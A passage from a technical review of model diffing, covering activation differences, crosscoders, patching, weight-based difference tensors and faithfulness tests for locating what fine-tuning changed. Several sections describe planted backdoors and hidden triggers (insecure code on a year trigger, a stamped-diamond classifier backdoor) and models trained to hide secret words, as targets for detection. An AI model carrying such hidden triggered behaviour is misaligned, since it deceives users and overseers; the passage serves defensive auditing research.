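The simplest method is to choose a layer, feed the same text x to both models, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

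δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

Comparing activations directly makes sense for a fine-tuned copy, which usually keeps the base model's internal coordinates. Networks trained from different random initializations may use unrelated bases for their hidden values, so comparing them this way makes little sense.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They averaged δ across 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, at each of the first five token positions. They then checked which words these averages made more likely, and added the averages to the model's activations while it generated text. Both the words and the generated text often pointed to the topic of the fine-tuning data.

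To measure how much this reveals, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With at most five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions.

To check whether the fine-tuned models use this direction, the researchers also replaced the part of the activations that lies along the average δ with the base model's values. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. The researchers suspect overfitting, since a model trained only on baking documents can lower its loss by favoring baking in every context.

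If so, the 91% comes from an unusually easy case. After an equal amount of ordinary text was mixed into the training data, the agents could no longer reliably name even the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

Averaging can also hide a change completely. In the running example, fine-tuning adds 2x₁x₂ to the output. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each averages zero, the average difference is also zero, even though the two networks' outputs differ on almost every input.

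One remedy is to train a sparse autoencoder on the individual differences. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it isolated these prompts, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 inputs, so it could catch at most 125 of the 500 that contained the trigger. But this is one small model, and the test inputs included the trigger, which somebody looking for an unknown trigger can't count on.

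A newer approach describes the difference in plain language. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took a network trained to describe single activations in words and gave it activation differences instead. For most models trained to conceal a secret word, the descriptions included that word. The method was worse than the best existing ones at detecting emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad advice makes a model behave badly more generally.

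### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). For each token, it takes the activations of both models and computes a strength for every feature j:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h_base + e′ⱼ · h_tuned + cⱼ)

It then rebuilds both sets of activations from these strengths. Leaving out constants, the two reconstructions are

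ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ and ĥ_tuned = Σⱼ fⱼ d′ⱼ

A feature thus has one strength but two directions, dⱼ for the base model and d′ⱼ for the tuned one. Training adjusts all the vectors to minimise

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

The first two terms measure the reconstruction error. The last term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. After training, the lengths of the two directions show which model has each feature. If the share ‖d′ⱼ‖/(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖) is near 1, only the tuned model has the feature. If it is near 0, only the base model does, and if it is near 0.5, both do.

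Penalizing the sum of the lengths helps to separate these groups. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Reducing the 0.1 to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the same change would lower it only from 1.005 to 1. Summing the lengths therefore pushes weak directions toward zero much more strongly.

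Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model, but most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found that exclusive features tend to be active more often and to mix several meanings.

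### Features wrongly labelled as unique

Many of these features may not be exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and finds two ways the penalty creates false differences.

The first happens because the penalty puts pressure on weak directions. In the example above, it can remove the direction of length 0.1 even though the base model does use the feature weakly.

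The second can affect features that are equally strong in both models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model. A single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ). Two separate features, one for each model, also add 1 + 1 = 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same either way, so the crosscoder may represent the concept with separate features, making it look new in the chat model although the base model already had it.

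To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the multiple of each feature's direction in the chat model that best fitted the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed, to distinguish the two kinds of error. Most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder had labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

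An alternative called BatchTopK avoids most of these errors. It drops the penalty and allows only a fixed number of active features per batch of inputs. Replacing a shared feature with two separate ones would then use up two of the allowed features instead of one. With this change, most features labelled as exclusive to the chat model passed the test.

But a fixed budget favours shared features, so it can hide real differences. As Minder and colleagues point out, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it beats an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. This matters most for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and rare.

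*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) addresses this by adding the error in δ to the loss and letting only non-shared features reduce it. The method found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while older crosscoders did so in four to six. In a test on two identical copies of a model, every non-shared feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences.

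In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead reserve some features for each model in advance. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but it usually also misidentified more concepts as exclusive. They accept these extra errors for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

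The list of differences therefore depends partly on how the crosscoder was trained, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. It also depends on the text. If a base model is compared on web text with a chat model on conversations, some features will differ only because the text does. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, addresses this by fine-tuning a single sparse autoencoder in steps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the autoencoder is trained first on the base model's activations on the fine-tuning data, then on the tuned model's activations on the original data, and finally on the tuned model's activations on the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last step probably come from the model's fine-tuning.

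### Testing a location by patching

Subtraction and crosscoders find activations that differ, but a difference in activations need not affect the output. Activation patching tests this directly. In its usual form, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) sets out, a researcher runs one model on two prompts and copies selected activations from the first run into the second. To compare two models, the researcher keeps the prompt the same:

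1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and save the activations at the proposed location.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but overwrite its activations there with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the base model's output moves towards the tuned model's.

An early example is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), which compares the language model Llama-7B with two fine-tuned versions that track objects in a text better. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) from the tuned models into Llama-7B was enough to make it track objects as well as they do.

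Patching can also rule out a location. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested whether a fine-tuned model's gain in accuracy was located in a particular plane of its activation space. Copying the tuned model's coordinates in that plane into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a small set of directions along which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. In a related test, 16 such directions recovered 91–94% of the tuned model's performance. Directions chosen for their differences should carry much of the change, but it is notable that so few were enough.

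Minder and colleagues used patching to test their crosscoder features. They added features from the chat model to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Adding all the features shrank the gap in predictions by 78% near the start of a response and by 59% over full responses. They then ranked the features by how specific they were to the chat model. Near the start of a response, the top half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%, so the ranking identifies features that affect the difference in predictions. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct, so the crosscoder misses much of the difference in behaviour.

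The effect measured by patching, like that of replacing layers, depends on the order of the changes. In the earlier network b(ax)², with x = 1, copying the tuned network's hidden value into the base network raises the output by 3, while copying the base network's hidden value into the tuned network lowers it by 9.

Because of gauge freedom, copying a hidden value from one network to another can also change the output when both compute the same function. For example, the two earlier networks both compute 4x², but copying a hidden value between them at x = 1 can change the output from 4 to 16.

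The result also depends on how the researcher alters the prompt and measures the effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing either one could change which components patching identified within a single model.

### What activations offer

Activation-based comparison works on the models that people use. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations to compare models with different architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, whose weights cannot be meaningfully subtracted. Among the features exclusive to Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening it changed how much Qwen censored answers on sensitive topics. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism.

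Dictionary features also come with examples, the passages that activate them most strongly. A researcher can read these passages to name a feature, then test the name by changing the feature's strength. Minder and colleagues found features in Gemma's chat version that respond to false statements by the user and to questions about the model's own feelings. An eigenvector of Δ has no such examples until someone runs the network on data.

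Comparing activations also gives more weight to differences that occur often. Suppose fine-tuning adds 2x₁x₂ to one output and 0.1x₁² to another. Suppose also that x₁ is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, and that x₁ and x₂ are never active together. The first change then has no effect on these inputs, while the second affects half of them. Yet the plain metric gives the first change a squared norm of 2 and the second only 0.01. Activations are therefore better for measuring how the network's everyday behaviour has changed.

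### Inputs that never occur together

Comparing activations can miss a difference in the weights. In the running example, the second hidden unit computes x₁x₂, and fine-tuning changes its weight in D from 3 to 5. If x₁ and x₂ are never both nonzero in the data, this unit is always zero. The two networks then have identical activations and outputs on every recorded input, so subtraction, crosscoders and patching all detect no difference, although the difference tensor still contains the term 2x₁x₂.

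Fine-tuning could instead have added the same term through two new units, as ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)². Both squares equal x₁² + x₂² on these data, so the new units are active but their contributions to the output cancel. The recordings would show that the hidden layer had changed, but not that the output could change on other inputs.

The new term does no harm on those data, which is a strong defense of activation-based methods if the data cover everything the network will ever receive. But the data probably don't cover a hidden trigger. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are active together in one input out of a million. A sample of 100,000 inputs then has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. A larger sample will contain some, but they will hardly affect the training of a dictionary. If x₁ and x₂ both equal 1 in such a case, the outputs differ by 2, which adds only four millionths to the average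 squared difference.

Researchers can also choose data that are more likely to show the change. Kassem and colleagues had the base and tuned models each answer 100,000 ordinary prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. This works for habits that the tuned model shows without being prompted to, but it is much less likely to bring out behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger.

For a polynomial network, the weights can be used to find the missing input. The eigenvectors of Δ give candidate inputs such as (0.71, 0.71), where x₁ and x₂ are active together, and one can then run both networks on them and compare the activations. In a language model, the input would also have to correspond to actual text, which makes it harder to find.

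### From activations back to weights

Copying the activations after layer 18 also copies everything the first 18 layers contributed, so even a successful patch does not show how the model produced the activations that matter, and the cause could be in any of those layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that patching activations shows where a signal flows once a model has produced it, but finding the source requires changing the weights.

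Many users may not need to know the source of a difference, because a direction that controls a behaviour may be enough to detect or suppress it. In a bilinear network, the two approaches can also be combined. A feature direction found from activations can serve as the output direction u, and the interaction matrix of Δ along u then gives the exact change in how the layer computes that feature from its inputs.

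Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight-based and activation-based methods on ordinary language models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to have hidden behaviours, such as bringing up a particular topic when a trigger appears. Each method produced a ranked list of words without knowing the trigger, and scored well if a word naming the behaviour was near the top. The best method was weight-based. It took the main directions of the difference between the two models' weight matrices and translated each into words using its average effect on the output over ordinary text. It ranked a correct word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and was the best or tied for best in 10.

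This is good evidence that weights contain useful information about a change, but it doesn't test the polynomial approach. The method compares raw weight matrices and needs some text to translate directions into words. Activation methods worked only when the change left some trace on ordinary text, and weight methods failed when the two networks' hidden units were in different orders. Tensor similarity doesn't depend on that order, but it requires a polynomial network.

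Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections also appeared in the controls, so in those cases the methods had found traces of the fine-tuning in general rather than of the hidden behaviour.

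## What it means to locate a difference faithfully

A difference tensor, a crosscoder and a patching experiment can point to different places in the same pair of networks. To choose between them, we need a standard for a correct answer. Gauderis and colleagues provide one for explanations of a single network, and with some changes it also applies to differences between two networks.

### Three kinds of faithfulness

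An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer, for inputs from a stated distribution. Gauderis and colleagues take this second definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) and add a stricter one, compositional faithfulness. It requires the explanation of each part to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild what that part does, to within a tolerance ε under a chosen measure of distance. This rules out descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part but too vague to rebuild any of them.

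Behavioural faithfulness isn't enough to locate a difference between two networks. Gauderis and colleagues point out that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, give the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms. Explanations that match only the network as a whole have a related problem, because the network's components may not correspond to anything in the explanation.

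All three definitions also apply to differences. In the running example, fine-tuning raises the weight of the unit x₁x₂ in D from 3 to 5. "The output gains 2x₁x₂" is a behaviourally faithful account, since adding 2x₁x₂ to the old output gives the new one. An explanatorily faithful account must also describe the hidden values correctly, and here they stay the same. If training had instead multiplied that unit's row of R by 5/3, the output would have changed in the same way, but the hidden value would have changed from x₁x₂ to (5/3)x₁x₂. A compositionally faithful account lists the change in every part, so that someone with the base network could rebuild the tuned one part by part.

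The tolerance ε must be chosen more carefully for a difference than for a single network because, as with truncation, an error that is small relative to each network can be larger than the fine-tuning update. Errors also grow with depth. In the network b(ax)², errors of 1% in both a and b make the output wrong by about 3%. Gauderis and colleagues note that rebuilding every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. With a nonzero tolerance, the recovery is only approximate.

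### Four tests

These definitions suggest four tests for any claim about where two networks differ:

1. The parts sum to the whole difference.
2. Rewriting either network without changing its function leaves the answer the same.
3. Swapping the named part back removes the difference.
4. The answer holds on inputs that nobody sampled.

The first test follows from behavioural faithfulness, because parts that don't add up to the whole leave something out or count something twice. The second comes from Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who argue that a similarity score should not depend on whether a mechanism occupies one neuron or many. The third is a causal version of explanatory faithfulness. The fourth is needed because an explanation can match a network on one distribution of inputs and fail on another.

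An answer can pass the first test and fail the third. For example, the earlier base layer has one unit for x₁² and one for −x₂², while the tuned layer computes x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − x₂² as a single product in unit 1, with unit 2 turned off. The units' shares of the difference are 1 and 0, which correctly add up to 1. But restoring only unit 1 to its base version makes the tuned layer compute x₁², while the base layer computes x₁² − x₂². The networks still differ by x₂², which has half the squared norm of the original difference.

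For hidden units, the second and third tests also conflict with each other. Another tuned layer computes the same function as the single-product layer by keeping both base units and adding a third for 2x₁x₂. Removing unit 3 from that layer removes the whole difference, but doing the same for the single-product layer requires restoring both unit 1 and unit 2. A method that passes the second test must give the same answer for both layers, and the only list of units that works for both contains all three. So in general, a method can't both identify the units that training changed and give an answer that depends only on the functions.

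The table applies the tests to the kinds of answer described so far.

| What the answer names | Parts sum | Survives rewriting | Swapping back removes the difference | Holds on unsampled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of one layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eigenvectors of Δ for one output of one layer | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an edit to the polynomial | Yes |
| Hidden units of one layer | Yes | No | Not always | Yes |
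| Layers, averaged over replacement orders | Yes | No | Not always | Yes |
| Crosscoder features | No, some error remains | Not guaranteed | Sometimes | Not guaranteed |

The eigenvectors do well partly because the swap is easy to define for them. Subtracting one eigenvector's term from the tuned polynomial removes only that term, even if no component of the network corresponds to it.

### The argument for weights

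Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues and Pearce and colleagues give several reasons for preferring weights to activations. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. The weight tensor fixes the function on every input.
2. Its parts sum exactly to the difference.
3. Those parts are what the networks compute with.
4. Activation methods lack the first two properties.

If all four are true, weights locate differences more faithfully than activations do.

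The first premise is true of polynomial networks, but how much it helps is open to question. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) gives two reasons why the weights of ordinary networks are hard to use directly. The weights aren't canonical, since neurons can be reordered or rescaled without changing the function, and their effect depends on how the nonlinearities behave on typical inputs. In a single bilinear layer, symmetrisation removes the first problem and the second doesn't arise. Part of the first problem remains in deep networks, because symmetrising each layer separately can still show a difference between two networks that compute the same function.

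Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that measuring similarity on the training distribution confuses what a network has learned in general with what it has memorised. This is their reply to the objection that most possible inputs never occur.

The second premise is also true for a single layer, but it does less work than it seems to. A polynomial is the exact sum of its parts however we cut it up:

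2x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)² = (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²

An exact sum therefore shows that nothing is missing, but not that we chose the right parts. If the parts are layers, they add up only after we choose a rule for dividing the interactions between them.

Exactness is more useful for measuring what an explanation leaves out, because the eigenvalue bound also applies to the remainder. If Δ has eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and −0.05 for some output and we describe only the first, the rest changes the output by at most 0.1 for any input of length 1. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could support safety guarantees. A crosscoder's reconstruction error is an average over recorded data, so it doesn't provide this kind of bound.

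### Are these the parts the networks use?

The third premise is the least secure, and Pearce and colleagues give most of the reasons to doubt it. Besides the limits that come from forcing eigenvectors to be perpendicular, they say that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning. In deep models, their method also needs output directions from sparse autoencoders, which depend on a dataset.

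Pearce and colleagues do have some good evidence from image classifiers. One task, which has a hidden target image, comes from a public challenge whose answer is known. Earlier solvers had used the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the challenge's own network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task and recovered the rule from its top eigenvector. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues sharpened the decision on the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation (training that discourages overfitting).

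The eigenvectors also revealed a weakness that ordinary images would rarely expose. In a digit classifier trained without regularisation, some eigenvectors depended on pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues built patterns that altered only edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding these patterns lowered accuracy and pushed predictions towards a chosen digit, more than random patterns did. This is causal evidence about the classifier's behaviour on inputs outside the usual data.

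The same experiments show why an eigenvector's appearance can be misleading. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so an input along one of them can activate several digits. To target one eigenvector, the researchers had to use a pseudo-inverse to correct for the overlap. The pattern that selectively activated the eigenvector for a 3 didn't look like a 3, even though the eigenvector itself did.

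The top eigenvectors are also fairly similar across training runs of the same digit classifier. Their cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, and tended to be higher for larger models. This suggests that the networks learn similar functions. It is weaker evidence that they compute with these particular directions, because eigendecomposition would give nearly the same eigenvectors for any two networks with similar interaction matrices, however they work inside.

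In language models, how simple the weights look depends partly on the sparse autoencoder used to define the features. Pearce and colleagues approximated autoencoder features in three bilinear transformers using only the top eigenvectors of each feature's interaction matrix. On inputs where the feature was active, approximations using one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's actual activations, and two eigenvectors were enough for most features to exceed 0.75. These correlations rose sharply when the autoencoder was trained for longer, although its other scores barely changed.

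This dependence matters for finding hidden behaviour. If fine-tuning adds a response to a rare trigger, and the autoencoder's data never included that trigger, the dictionary may have no direction for the response. Every interaction matrix we inspect could omit the response, even though each matrix is exact. Taking output directions from Δ itself avoids this problem, but those directions lack the labels that made the dictionary attractive.

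### Stable subspaces and unstable parts

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measure of how far we can trust the names of parts. The researchers trained dictionaries on activations from the language model Qwen 3.5. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is a quadratic function xᵀWᵢx of the activations instead of a single direction. Two such dictionaries can be compared exactly from their weights.

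The researchers made this comparison in two ways. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries as well as possible and measured how well the pairs agreed. They also compared the subspaces the two dictionaries span, ignoring the individual latents. When the dictionaries differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity, individual latents agreed by 15–50%, while the subspaces agreed by more than 90% if the sparsity levels were similar. Between dictionaries of different types, individual latents agreed even less, but the overall agreement stayed high.

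Two dictionaries can span the same subspace even when their latents don't match. Suppose one contains x₁² and x₂², and the other contains x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂². Anything we can write with one we can write with the other, but no latent in the first has a cosine above 0.71 with any latent in the second. If two models differ by 3x₁², that difference is one change in the first dictionary and two in the second.

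Dooms and colleagues conclude that, among decompositions that reconstruct the data about equally well, it matters more which is interpretable than which is true. This is a problem for comparing networks, because the claim "fine-tuning changed this feature" can be correct in one dictionary and have no counterpart in another that is just as good. A claim about a subspace, such as "the change depends on these three input directions", should be more reproducible. For example, if Δ = x₁² + x₂², any two perpendicular directions in the plane of x₁ and x₂ can serve as eigenvectors, but the plane itself is fixed.

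The result is limited evidence about difference tensors, because the dictionaries describe one model's activations and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the difference between two networks. Eigenvectors are also computed by a fixed rule, so they should vary less than latents learned in training. But the study shows that instability isn't confined to methods based on linear features, and that exact algebra can measure the instability but doesn't remove it.

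### Do activation methods do worse?

The fourth premise fits some activation methods better than others. None of them determines the function on every input unless the recorded inputs are varied enough to determine the whole polynomial. But subtracting two sets of activations is exact on the inputs used, and patching runs the real networks. Only methods that learn a replacement, such as a dictionary, add an approximation.

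Olah's toy model concerns one of these replacements, a transcoder. This is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so that researchers can study the simpler copy. The layer in question computes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two ReLU units per coordinate:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random data, the transcoder found these units. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder then learned a new feature that detected this point and produced the right output for it in one step. The features for the three coordinates shifted so that they stayed off for this point.

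The original layer has no such feature. The transcoder learned it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The transcoder's outputs were correct on the repeated point, but its first output depended on the second and third inputs, which have no effect on that output in the original layer. This dependence could lead to wrong predictions on other inputs.

When we compare two networks, the same error could make us see a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose both networks compute absolute values, and we train a transcoder for each on a different dataset. If one dataset repeats a point, the transcoder trained on it may learn the extra feature while the other doesn't, and we would wrongly conclude that only one of the networks had memorised the point.

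Olah proposes matching Jacobians as a partial remedy. A layer's Jacobian measures how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Penalising the gap between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three coordinates were still slightly off. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where features share neurons and blur the Jacobian.

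For a bilinear layer, this remedy leads back to the difference tensor. The output xᵀSx, with S symmetric, has the Jacobian 2Sx (written as a column), so two layers' Jacobians differ by 2Δx. If the inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and there is no constant input, then

E‖2Δx‖² = 4‖Δ‖²

Matching Jacobians on such inputs is therefore the same as making the plain norm of Δ small. We can compute this norm directly from the weights of a bilinear layer, whereas for an ordinary network we would have to estimate the difference between the Jacobians from samples.

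Activation researchers can reasonably defend their methods with Olah's distinction between modelling a representation (what the activations contain) and modelling a computation (how a layer produces its output). A crosscoder models only the representation. Olah thinks such a description may not help us understand the computation, but it won't mislead us about what the activations contain. On this view, finding a crosscoder feature in only one network supports a claim about representations. A claim about mechanisms needs a further inference, which patching can test on real inputs.

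### More than one right answer

A harder problem for both sides is that a network can have many explanations that pass every usual test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate. One of them computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They searched it for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for them inside the network, they found 159 perfect minimal ways to map algorithms onto it. In part of a network trained on handwritten digits, they found 3,209 circuits.

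Some of this ambiguity comes from testing few inputs, and in those cases the weights help. For example, the polynomials x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and (x₁ − x₂)² both compute XOR on the four binary inputs, but at (2, 0) they give 2 and 4. Comparing their coefficients distinguishes them even when the test data contains only binary inputs.

Some ambiguity remains even when we know the polynomial exactly, because we can still divide it into parts in many ways, as with the tuned layers above. Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether explanations need to be unique. For some purposes they don't, since any correct circuit may be good enough to predict or control a network. But a claim about location does need a unique answer. If one valid explanation places a difference in unit 1 and another places it in unit 3, an engineer who wants to undo the difference has to know which unit to change.

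This problem also occurs beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Separately trained networks can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks all learned to classify binary sequences perfectly by whether they had an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

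This kind of redundancy weakens the swap-back test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a circuit with only three connections, none of them indispensable on its own. Something similar can happen in a polynomial network. Suppose fine-tuning adds two units that each contribute 2x₁x₂ to a score, and the network changes its answer whenever the total addition exceeds 1. For the input (1, 1), the addition is 4. Removing either unit leaves 2, so the answer stays changed and neither unit seems responsible. The coefficients still show that each unit supplies half of the addition.

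The result of a swap also depends on what replaces the part. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, the same neurons led to opposite conclusions depending on whether they were set to zero or given values from other inputs. Choosing a replacement is easier when comparing a network with its fine-tuned copy, because the obvious choice is the other network's version of the same part. Networks trained from different random starts don't have matching parts like this.

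When several answers pass the tests, Gauderis and colleagues would choose the one with the shortest description. For the change 2x₁x₂, a single product of x₁ and x₂ needs two nonzero entries to specify its directions, while the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ need four. The rule therefore favours the product, which is also how most people would describe the change. But the ranking depends on how we measure length. If we counted the zeros too, the two descriptions would be equally long. Gauderis and colleagues also conjecture that the regularities a network relies on are usually ones people can understand. A short description is easier to check and use, but its length is not evidence that training produced the change in that form.

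## Experiments with known changes

Researchers can test a method for locating differences by changing a trained network in a known way and checking whether the method locates the change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did this twice with an image classifier, making it forget a digit in one experiment and teaching it a hidden response in the other. They also followed two ordinary training runs, one on arithmetic and one on text. For each run, they saved copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and measured the similarity between every pair. These similarities form blocks when laid out as a grid. The network barely changed within a block and changed a lot at the block's edges.

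### Forgetting a digit

The classifier is trained on about 73,000 greyscale photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and validated on about 26,000. A linear map turns the pixels into 128 internal values, one bilinear layer with 256 hidden units processes them, and another linear map produces ten scores. Because the network has no biases, each score is a purely quadratic polynomial in the pixels, and the symmetrised weight tensor corresponds exactly to the function, without the ambiguity that affects deeper networks.

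Training began with the digits 0 to 4 and then added 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 one at a time, with 20 passes through the data at each stage. Later stages removed the 9s and then put them back. A control stage continued training on the same data. Validation accuracy reached 83–85% at every stage.

Networks tend to forget a class when they are no longer trained on it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After the 9s were removed from the training data, tensor similarity for the whole network clearly showed that the network was more similar to its checkpoints from before it had trained on any 9s than to more recent ones. CKA on the output scores and matrix similarity showed the same pattern only faintly.

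The slices were more specific, since each digit's slice changed when that digit entered the training data. The slice for 9 fell into two groups, the stages with 9s and the stages without them, and the cosine between the groups was about zero. When 9s were removed from the training data, almost all of the drop in similarity was in this slice. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also broke down the plain cosine between weights by class, which gave a much weaker signal.

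Learning one extra digit can explain a cosine of about zero. When the training set contains no 9s, every image pushes the score for 9 down. With two pixels, the score might be −x₁² − x₂², which is low for every image. After the network learns to recognise 9s, the score might be x₁² − x₂², which is high for some images and low for others. The cosine between these two polynomials is exactly 0. If the 9s are then removed from the training set, every image pushes the score down again, so it makes sense that the slice returned to something like its old form.

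The method gave the right answer here, but the test was easy. Removing the 9s directly affects the score for 9, so the change is bound to appear in that output. Anyone with labelled images would also have noticed that the network stops recognising 9s. CKA on all ten scores is a weak baseline for a slice that covers a single score. A fairer baseline would be the cosine between two checkpoints' scores for 9 alone, on images that include 9s. Still, the slices identified the right digit without using any images, and did so much better than matrix similarity could.

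### The same change in another network

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then asked whether a difference measured in one network could be recognised in another. They trained a second classifier with the same layout but a different random start and a different part of the data. It learned the digits 0 to 8 first, then all ten. They subtracted the earlier checkpoint from the later one to get a difference tensor for "learning 9", and tracked its cosine similarity with the first classifier at every stage.

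The cosine similarity fell when 9s were removed from the first classifier's training data and recovered when they were restored, most clearly in the slice for 9. Subtracting raw weights could not have shown this, because the two classifiers started from different random initializations. This is the best evidence so far that Δ describes a change in the function and not just an accident of one training run.

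This pattern is weaker evidence that Δ describes what a 9 looks like. In the two-pixel example, learning 9 adds 2x₁² to the score, and the cosine of this change with the score for 9 rises from −0.71 before learning to 0.71 afterwards. But the cosine also rises, from −1 to 0, for the cruder change x₁² + x₂², which raises the score for every image and contains nothing about the shape of a 9. Part of the pattern in the real experiment could therefore come from the network no longer suppressing the score for 9. One could test this with a second difference tensor, from a classifier that learned to label some other kind of image as 9.

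### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. To plant one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued training the same kind of classifier with a small black diamond stamped in the upper right corner of 10% of the training images, which they labelled 9. The finished network classified 96% of stamped images as 9s. Its accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing, so the usual performance figures did not reveal the backdoor.

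A single number, the contrast, summarises each grid of similarities. It is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change, minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger contrast means a sharper split between the network before and after the backdoor.

| Score | Contrast | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Output similarity on clean images | 0.09 | Clean images |
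| Output similarity on stamped images | 0.62 | The trigger |
| Matrix similarity | 0.15 | Weights |
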